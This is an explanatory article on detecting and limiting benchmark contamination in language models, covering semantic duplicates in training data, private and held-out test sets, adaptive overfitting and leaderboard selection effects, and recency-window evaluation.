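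Few developers publish this much. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some public base models can recite whole test items with their answers, and it calls for decontamination reports to become routine.

### Canary strings

Benchmark makers can make the search easier by putting a canary string, a long random code that would almost never occur anywhere else, in the benchmark's files. A developer who knows the code can drop every document that contains it, without needing a copy of the questions or having to choose n or a threshold. After training, the developer can also test whether the model can complete the code from its first few characters. If it can, its training data probably included the benchmark's files or another page that quoted the code.

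Filtering by canary string works only on copies that keep the string. A student who posts one question on a forum is unlikely to include it, and a programmer who converts a benchmark to another format may keep only the question and answer columns. Paraphrases and translations usually lose the string too. If a developer cuts files into pieces before filtering, the filter removes only the piece that contains the string. A canary string is therefore good protection only against a crawl of the original files, and only if the developer filters for it.

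### A copy with different code

One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. For example, given [1, [2, 3]], the function should return [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of lists left to unpack. It takes elements off the end one at a time, puts any list it finds back on the stack, and finally reverses the result.

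In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, another version of their study of Olmo 3, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a function in the training data that does the same job as the test item's solution in a different way. It goes through the list from the beginning and calls itself whenever an element is another list. The description is worded differently, the variables have different names, and the two programs share no sequence of four words. A filter that looks for matching sequences of 8 or 13 words would miss this function, although a model that learned it would have learned a complete answer to the test item.

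Yang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that simple variations of test items escape existing detection methods, and that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on these variations could reach very high scores. They proposed an "LLM decontaminator", which searches for training examples similar in meaning to test items, then has a language model judge whether each one is a rephrased test item. It found previously unknown overlaps in real datasets.

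The search relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this for two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value does not prove that two texts are equivalent, since two puzzles about the same family can be very similar but have different answers. The second step is meant to remove these false matches.

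### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues used the same combination of search and judgement on a larger scale. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data used to fine-tune its instruction-following version. For each problem in MBPP and in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, they took the 0.1% of training examples most similar to it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked 100 of these, either the closest or a random sample, for duplicates, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked any it found. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand and mostly agreed with the models.

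The Olmo team had already filtered the training data by the usual methods, but every MBPP problem still had at least one semantic duplicate in it, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

The share of problems with a duplicate depends on how thoroughly researchers search. For CodeForces, it was 28% when they checked only the closest match for each problem. They searched just 1% of the pretraining data, and searching the rest would probably have raised the share above 76%. The share also depends on what counts as equivalent. The judging model sometimes misclassified training problems that contained a CodeForces problem as part of a larger task.

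The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, the reasoning benchmark from their fine-tuning experiments, and its closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.4. For ZebraLogic, the reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of 70% of the test items, though the other version of the study reported at least 49.5%. An ordinary n-gram filter can find exact copies, so the team missed these because of how it applied the filter.

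### What duplicates do to a score

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves to find out whether duplicates inflate scores. They trained on exact copies of the items, artificial semantic duplicates, or examples that were merely similar. Each time, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether it had gained a broader skill. Where they made several kinds of duplicate, the table gives the range.

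| Benchmark and training data | Half used in training | Half held back | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MuSR, similar examples | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
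| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| ZebraLogic, similar examples | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP, similar examples | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On both halves of MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies. The gain did not spread to the related benchmark, a set of detective puzzles. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model got better at MuSR's type of question but not at similar reasoning elsewhere.

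The other two benchmarks fit that description less well. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by about 9 points. The researchers suggest that these puzzles and their accompanying reasoning differed too much from the originals. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves but also added almost 12 points on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. That looks more like a real improvement in programming than inflation, and the researchers suggest that the varied duplicates forced the model to generalise.

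Some of the 20-point gain on MuSR may have come from imitating good reasoning on this type of question. Each training example included worked reasoning from a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.5, and the gains were larger with a better teacher model.

In a second experiment with less contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 5% of the examples replaced by semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, four for each item. The contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on that half and 10 to 11 points higher on the other. When exact copies were used instead, Olmo 3 gained nothing on the half left out of training, while the two Qwen models gained about as much as they did from semantic duplicates. Olmo's result suggests that imitating the teacher's reasoning was not enough on its own to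 raise scores on the omitted half.

The researchers call this dose realistic because it matches the rate they found for MBPP, where about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicated any given item. But MBPP consists of very common programming tasks, and MuSR had no natural duplicates. The rate for most benchmarks is probably between the two, so the 10 to 11 points are better read as evidence that the effect exists than as an estimate of typical inflation.

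### A test set with the label "train"

In July 2026 a German research consortium reported a case of this kind in Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters that it had just released. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, whose training data included a collection called QA-base. The consortium had made QA-base by paraphrasing the training questions of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German, to give the model legitimate practice. Shortly after the release, people examining the published collection noticed that it also contained paraphrased questions from the test set of GPQA, including GPQA Diamond.

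The mistake happened because the consortium's program selected splits by name. GPQA has no training questions, but its whole test set is on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face in a single split with the default name "train". The program therefore paraphrased the test questions and machine-translated them into German. When the consortium checked the rest of QA-base, it found three more benchmarks that had been included for the same reason, none of which it had used to evaluate the model.

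QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for its stage of training, and the GPQA questions were just part of it. But that stage came near the end of pretraining, when the model has less time to forget. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during that stage. Nobody monitoring the scores saw anything unusual, because the rise was gradual and HumanEval rose by even more. Nobody can say how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak without a copy of the model trained with the leaked questions removed. The initial report had put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of an Nvidia model with the same architecture on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

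The consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model it had compared, and published a corrected version of QA-base. It now checks each dataset's splits against a list based on the original publications, which addresses the cause of the contamination. It also now searches the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with its whole evaluation suite, though this search would probably have missed many of the GPQA items because they were paraphrases and translations.

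According to The Decoder, Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, cited the case as evidence that openness works, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. The Olmo 3 error was found in the same way.

### Similar text and legitimate subject matter

If n-gram filters miss so much, a developer could instead delete everything that an embedding model finds similar to a test item, but this would also remove things a model ought to learn. Flattening a nested list, for example, is a standard exercise, and programmers often write functions to do it without having heard of MBPP. At 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each item, removing the duplicates of the 420 MBPP items in the fine-tuning experiment would delete up to 17% of the examples. The true figure would be lower because many examples must duplicate several items, but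 that would still be a large loss for the sake of one benchmark.

Removing word-for-word copies discards far less data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested a strict rule on DCLM, an open collection of web text, by dropping every row that shared even one run of 13 words with a set of benchmarks. This removed 0.13% of the 630 million rows. Paraphrases could have survived, so the paper's conclusion that a model trained on the remaining rows cannot have memorised the test items is too strong. But the experiment shows that a developer can apply a strict rule against exact overlap in web text and lose little data.

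Some developers instead deliberately seek out training data that resembles benchmark questions. *FLUX* (2026) describes a filter that favours web pages resembling the training questions of nine benchmarks, including MMLU, because models trained on such pages score higher on the tests. Using the training questions is within the rules, but they resemble the test questions, so a filter like this probably also favours pages that paraphrase the test. A developer who uses one has more reason than most to look for semantic duplicates afterwards.

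Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader form of the objection. Training may now aim to cover every common task, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar, and semantic duplicates would then be useful data. They consider this goal reasonable but argue that developers who adopt it should say so, because a high score would no longer show that a model can handle new kinds of problems.

Their own null results suggest that the conflict is smaller than it seems. Fine-tuning on examples similar but not equivalent to test items barely changed the scores on MuSR and MBPP, and the score on ZebraLogic fell. A developer who wants to prevent inflation can therefore probably keep most text on the same subject as the test and focus on removing the equivalents.

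Whether to delete a training item that is equivalent to a test item depends on where it came from. The reworded GPQA questions existed only because a program had copied the test, so deleting them removes no independent source of knowledge about science. The list-flattening function was probably written by someone who needed to flatten a list. An embedding model cannot distinguish these cases, but a developer who records the source of each synthetic dataset often can. It makes sense to delete anything derived from a test, however much its wording has changed, and to keep what people wrote independently. If that independent text is kept, a high MBPP score shows only that a model can write common short functions, many of which it has seen before.

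## Building a private test set and limiting its use

The makers of a benchmark can keep test items off the web by not publishing them, instead of relying on developers to remove the items from their training data. They then need new items, a sound way to divide them, someone trustworthy to hold the answers, and a way to test models without revealing the questions.

### Writing and checking the items

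Benchmark makers usually write new items or buy unpublished ones. The research organisation Epoch AI had expert mathematicians write the problems for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio for the latest version of its ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, described in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The company Scale AI built part of SWE-bench Pro from startups' private code.

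The makers then search the web and the research literature for copies of each item and for anything that gives away its answer, because the item's author may not know of everything that has been published. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro, which appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

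Items also need to differ from one another, or a leak of one can give away several. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are small video games without instructions. The foundation checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. It also had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two of them completed at first sight, which rules out impossible items.

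### Splitting the items

Most makers publish some items to show the format. These also help detect contamination, because a model that does much better on them than on equally difficult private items has probably gained from exposure. To match the public and private parts, makers can group items by source, subject and difficulty, then divide each group at random. Close variants of one puzzle should stay in the same part, because training on one can help with the others, as happened with the two halves of MuSR.

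A random split does little to protect material that was already public. Suppose a benchmark's makers collect 1,000 exam questions from the web, publish 500 and keep the rest private. The private half is as likely as the public half to be in a model's training data, because crawlers could collect all the original pages. The split hides only which questions are on the test. A contaminated model will also score about the same on both halves, which wrongly suggests that it isn't contaminated.

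### Who holds the answers

The makers of a private test set have to decide who keeps the questions and where the models run. The main options differ in who can see the questions and which models can take the test.

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Which models can take the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the test | The developer | Its own, and others through their interfaces | Outsiders have to trust the developer |
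| A third party sends questions to the developer's interface | The third party, and the developer if it looks at the prompts | Almost any | The questions leave the third party's control |
| A third party runs the model itself | The third party and its hosting company | Models with downloadable weights | It excludes most of the leading models |
| Entrants upload models to a submission server | The server's operator | Those that fit on the server | Entrants can learn from repeated scores |
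| Both sides use secure hardware | Neither the developer nor the hardware's owner | Those whose developers take part | It is complex to set up and check |

To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send it each question as ordinary text. The developer can log the questions and the model's answers, and its staff may later train on those logs without noticing that they contain a benchmark. The tester keeps the answer key, but if the model scores 90%, logs of the run contain correct answers to 90% of the questions.

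The usual defence is a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the developer agrees not to keep the prompts. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the developer complies. ARC Prize requires such agreements but acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time. It also keeps web search off, because a model's search queries could reveal private tasks.

If a model's weights are downloadable, a tester can run it without going through its developer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks, for data security. The model did equally well on public benchmarks there and on DeepSeek's own servers. But Fireworks returned so many errors that, for Tiers 1–3, Epoch tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full set, which made the score less precise.

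With a submission server, entrants upload their model and the questions stay on the server. The ARC Prize contests work this way on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Entries run without internet access and with limited computing power, so the score partly reflects how well the entrant can shrink a model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had twelve hours on four graphics processors. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters on this hardware, Frieder removed some of its parts and compressed many of the remaining weights to three bits each.

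Secure hardware could keep both the developer's weights and the tester's questions private. Some processors can run programs in memory that even the machine's owner cannot read, and they produce a signed record of the code they have loaded. The developer sends encrypted weights, the tester sends encrypted questions, and each checks the record to confirm that the program will release only the score. *TRUCE* (Rajore et al., 2024) proposes private benchmarking with this kind of hardware, among other methods. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and inspect the program.

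### FrontierMath and its funder

Control of a private test set gets complicated when an AI developer pays for it, as FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many contributing mathematicians did not know the details. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

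The benchmark has four tiers of difficulty. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest, with their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20 completely.

The holdout allows a direct check of whether access to solutions raised scores. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The check is weak because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so the gap would need to be about 15 points to stand out from chance. An earlier result also gives no sign of an advantage from access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems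 at least once, including five of the 20 held out.

A developer can benefit from access without training on the problems, for example by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Withholding solutions also protects the test less as models improve. OpenAI has the questions but not the solutions for the held-out part of Tiers 1–3, and a model that can solve most of those questions can supply the missing solutions. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on those tiers and 88% on Tier 4 by June 2026. Anthropic took first place without access to the problems, which only OpenAI has.

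Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on the Tier 4 holdout through both OpenAI's web app and its API, so OpenAI's servers received the held-out questions. Withholding those problems from OpenAI is effective only if the company doesn't keep or use the prompts.

### Three levels of access in ARC-AGI

Anyone can download the ARC Prize Foundation's public tasks, but the foundation divides its private tasks by how much exposure it will accept. It uses a semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' interfaces and reserves a fully private set for its contest. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each of the two private sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games.

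The contest also uses separate test sets for feedback and final results. According to ARC Prize, the live leaderboard in 2025 used the semi-private set, and the foundation reported scores on the fully private set once, after entries had closed. Contestants could still tune their systems to the semi-private set, but they got no feedback from the fully private set while they were working.

The foundation accepts a result from outside the contest only if its public and semi-private scores are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. Each ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 tasks, so an uncontaminated system that solves about half of them would exceed the 3-point limit by chance more often than not, unless the two sets matched almost task for task.

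The 15-point limit has the opposite problem, because a system could gain a lot from exposure to the public games and still pass. The sets are also not designed to match. The foundation's April paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, but its current policy describes the public demonstration set as harder than the semi-private one.

Commercial models scored below 1% on the semi-private games in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reached 99.9% when ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's method of carrying its reasoning forward between moves.

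A leak through the interfaces could produce a rise like that, but scores can also rise without one. Contest entries have improved on tasks that were never sent to any developer's interface. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%.

### SWE-bench Pro and the quality of hidden items

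SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 programming tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out, and 276 form a commercial set from private code. Neither of the last two sets is published, but the held-out tasks come from public repositories, so a model may have trained on the original fixes. The commercial tasks are safer because their source code was private too.

OpenAI recommended this benchmark after finding contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, then audited its public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then examined each flagged task's code, ran tests and looked for common failures, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. The agent review found 200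 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so a correct solution could fail. Others had tests that didn't check part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. These faults help explain how the best model could pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, when so few were sound. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56.

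Contamination can also inflate scores more on broken tasks than on sound ones. If a test requires an arbitrary name that the instructions omit, like "edit_only" in the earlier SWE-bench task, a model is unlikely to pass unless it has seen the leaked fix.

FrontierMath had the same problem, although its makers kept nearly all of it private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed similar.

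Errors in a private test set can last longer because fewer people see the questions. Public tests can have errors too, and the broken tasks in OpenAI's audit were public. The unpublished tasks in SWE-bench Pro may have similar faults, but outsiders cannot check them. A benchmark maker needs to pay for independent review before the first test and protect the items during that review, because using an AI reviewer on a developer's servers sends the solutions there along with the questions.

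### How reuse wears out a hidden set

Even if no questions leak, each published score contains a little information about the answers. Developers who keep adjusting their models in response can end up fitting them to the test's specific questions, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting. How quickly this happens depends on whether developers choose their models before or after seeing the scores.

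Suppose the hidden set has n items, drawn at random from a much larger supply. A model's score will differ by chance from its true accuracy over the whole supply. For a model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the score is off by more than ε to

2 · exp(−2nε²)

For k models chosen in advance, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this limit equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

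ε = √[ ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ]

The error scales roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models tested and n is the number of test items, so it grows slowly as more models are tested. With 1,000 items and δ = 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the error is at most 4.3 percentage points for a single model, or at most 6.4 points for all of 100 models at once.

If each model depends on earlier scores, the limit on the error has to cover every model the developer might have built. If each score leads to one of two next steps, k scores can lead to about 2ᵏ different models. Replacing k with 2ᵏ turns log k into k · log 2, so the limit grows as √(k / n).

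For k = 100 and n = 1,000, √(log k / n) is 0.068, or about 7 points, while √(k / n) is 0.32, or about 32 points. These figures leave out the constants. With the constants included, the limit in the two-step example is 19 points, three times the limit for models chosen in advance.

A majority-vote attack shows that the danger is real. Blum and Hardt described one in *The Ladder* (2015), and it needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the hidden set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

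1. The attacker submits 100 sets of random answers, most of which score within a few points of 50%.
2. The attacker keeps every set that scored above 50% and reverses all the answers in every set that scored below.
3. For each question, the attacker submits whichever answer has the most votes among the 100 sets.

The final submission scores about 60%, whereas the best of the 100 random sets would score about 54%. On new questions, the final submission would still score 50%. Each random set's score typically differs from 50% by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. When the attacker adds up k sets, the signal on each question grows in proportion to k/√n, but the random variation grows only as √k, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to √(k / n). In this attack, the gain over chance is about √(k / n)/π, or 10 points.

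Developers rarely behave like this attacker. Their models make many of the same mistakes, so each new score reveals less about the test answers. A replication of the image benchmark ImageNet found little adaptive overfitting after years of reuse. The worst case still matters when a prize or a large contract depends on the result.

### Limiting what scores reveal

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, a leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step. Otherwise, it repeats the old best. With a step of 5 points and a displayed best of 50%, a set of random answers would have to score at least 55% to change the display. About nine times in ten, none of the 100 random sets would do so, and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

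The rule works because a score between 0 and 100% can rise by a step of η at most 1/η times. The developer's choices can branch only at those rises, so far fewer models are possible. A smaller step shows progress more precisely but allows more branches. With the best choice of η, the error in the leading score grows as the cube root of log(kn)/n.

For 100 looks at 1,000 items, that is about 23 points before constants, only a modest improvement on 32. The advantage is much larger in a long contest. After 10,000 looks, the figure is about 25 points, while √(k / n) has passed 100%. The drawback is that teams behind the leader get no feedback on small improvements.

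Dwork and colleagues proposed another method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A program compares a model's score on data the researcher already has with its score on the hidden set. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the first, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the hidden score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the test's makers need a new hidden set.

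When a computer can generate test items, organisers can make new ones for the final test. A 2026 contest on the platform AIcrowd does this with small neural networks. The organisers explain in a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, that they will rerun selected entries on networks generated from unused private random seeds. They will use enough networks to separate close competitors, and only those results will determine the prizes. Expert-written problems cost too much to replace after every round. ARC Prize instead limits how often developers can use its tests for feedback and releases a new version roughly once a year.

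### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can also get a misleading score by testing many variants and publishing only the best. Suppose 27 variants of a model each have a true accuracy of 60% but make different mistakes. On a test with 1,000 items, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, and the best of the 27 will score about 63% on average, about 3 points above its true accuracy.

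Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by asking people to choose the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test several private variants there and publish the result of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's user prompts and votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. The arena has no fixed set of answers to leak because its prompts come from users, but a developer with more of this data can train a model to suit those users. The arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

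A public record of every submission would help readers account for developers picking their best result. If a developer submits 27 variants and the best scores 3 points above their average, readers can see the gap and discount the top score accordingly. They can't do this when the leaderboard lists only the winner, because they don't know how many variants the developer tried.

### Training on the test task

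Even if the items stay secret, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar problems once the format is public. This training is not contamination in itself, but it changes what the score shows.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that newer models did better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K, even when trained with the same amount of computation. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same relevant practice data, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, so much of it had probably come from earlier practice with the task.

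Developers can now generate that practice automatically. A model invents new puzzles in the same format and attempts them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by design or by accident. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. This is good evidence that the model was familiar with the format, but it does not show that the model had seen the private tasks.

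The foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games deliberately unlike the public ones. One experiment supports this approach. Researchers wrote software to help models play three public games, and the foundation tested it on games they had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

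If the private games are different in kind from the public ones, a lower score on them may be due to difficulty or unfamiliarity rather than contamination of the public games. To separate these effects, a benchmark maker needs two private sets, one that matches the public items and one that doesn't.

The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since its release, so even a private set very different from the public one may not prevent practice for long. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the benchmark, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that jump with results on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, and did worse than its predecessor on a game with an unfamiliar combination of rules.

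Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one poor result could be an isolated failure, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what training data the company used. The comparison suggests that the improvement may have been narrow, but Witness would need many more unfamiliar games to test this.

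### Publishing a test that models cannot learn

A private test set makes it hard for other researchers to check the results, so some have looked for ways to publish a test safely. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi et al., 2023) proposes encrypting the test files. The test's makers can publish the key separately, because the aim is to stop automatic crawlers rather than determined people. The protection ends when someone posts a decrypted copy.

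Al-Lawati and colleagues propose replacing the text of each test question with vectors that a language model computes when it processes the question. Each layer of the model stores two vectors, called a key and a value, for every token, and the model uses them when it writes its answer. The published test would contain these vectors and one other internal state. A model can generate an answer from these, but standard training needs the original sequence of tokens. The correct answers stay in plain text, since they are of little use without the questions.

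Different models store different vectors, so testers would have to translate them from one "anchor" model to the model under test. An imperfect translation could lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. Testing a closed model would also require its developer's cooperation.

A more basic weakness is that, with the usual model design, anyone with the anchor model's weights could recover the question word for word from the published file. A token's value vector in the first layer depends only on that token, so they could compute this vector for every token in the model's vocabulary and match the results with the file. The makers cannot leave out the first layer, because a model needs every layer's vectors to write more than one token. Publishing the vectors in this form therefore does not appear to meet Al-Lawati and colleagues' requirement of irreversibility.

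### Whether private tests last longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, appear to provide evidence against private test sets. They studied 60 text benchmarks to find out which ones saturate, meaning that the best models score too close together for the test to separate them. If s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference, their index is

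exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with chance variation. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to have higher values, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets among the measures that do not prevent saturation.

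The count of 29 depends on how they calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 1,000-item test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, their method gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the full 1,000 items, the index would be about 0.0005. In their own checks, the order of the benchmarks was much more stable than the count.

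The comparison between public and private benchmarks is even weaker, because only four of the 60 were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate whether or not they are private, there is about a 6% chance that none of the four would saturate. Even that outcome would not have been convincing evidence that secrecy helps, so finding no difference is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Saturation is also the wrong measure of protection against contamination. The best models will eventually reach similar high scores on a clean test because they have learned the task, and Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation can reflect real mastery. But models can also saturate a contaminated test by remembering the answers, and the index would be the same. Measuring what secrecy prevents would require comparing the same models' scores on matched public and private items, which an index based on the gap between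 five models does not do.

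## Testing only on material newer than the model

A recency window limits the score to items first published after a given date, normally the model's training cut-off. Because these items were not available when the training data was collected, they don't have to be hidden like the questions in a private test set. The method needs a steady supply of new items and a reliable cut-off date, but developers' stated dates are often less reliable than they appear.

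### The procedure

The tester starts by dating each item from its earliest publication anywhere, not from the day it was added to the benchmark. A contest problem is normally published on the day of the contest. A software task has two dates, when the fault was reported and when it was fixed. If training ended between them, the model may have seen the question but not the answer. A cautious tester uses the earlier date.

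The tester then needs the model's training cut-off, which usually comes from the developer. If the developer hasn't published one, the tester can use the release date instead. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that the release date is a firm upper limit on the cut-off only for models with downloadable weights. A developer can keep changing a model that runs on its own servers.

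A margin after the cut-off allows for stray later data and for items that circulated before their official date. If T is the cut-off, g the margin and d the date of an item, the item counts only if

d > T + g

To compare several models on the same items, the tester uses only items published after the latest of the models' training cut-offs. A longer margin after that date makes contamination less likely but leaves fewer items.

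Finally, the tester scores the model on both the earlier and later items and plots accuracy by month. A sudden drop at the cut-off suggests that exposure inflated the earlier scores. A slow decline over the whole period more likely means that the problems got harder.

### The drops of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported how GPT-4 had done on very easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It had solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The stated cut-off for GPT-4's training data was September 2021.

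Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up with 8,116 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them from after the cut-off. Newer problems might be harder, so they accounted for each problem's difficulty rating. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If GPT-4 had learned from copies, it should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before the cut-off.

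They found that before the cut-off, each extra unit on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. After the cut-off, the estimate was zero, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. This is stronger evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone, because if people had merely copied the easiest problems to GitHub, the link would probably have appeared on both sides of the cut-off.

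The same study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Neither model solved any of the 73 puzzles published after the cut-off. The models had to give the final number without running any code, so their correct answers to older puzzles were already suspicious.

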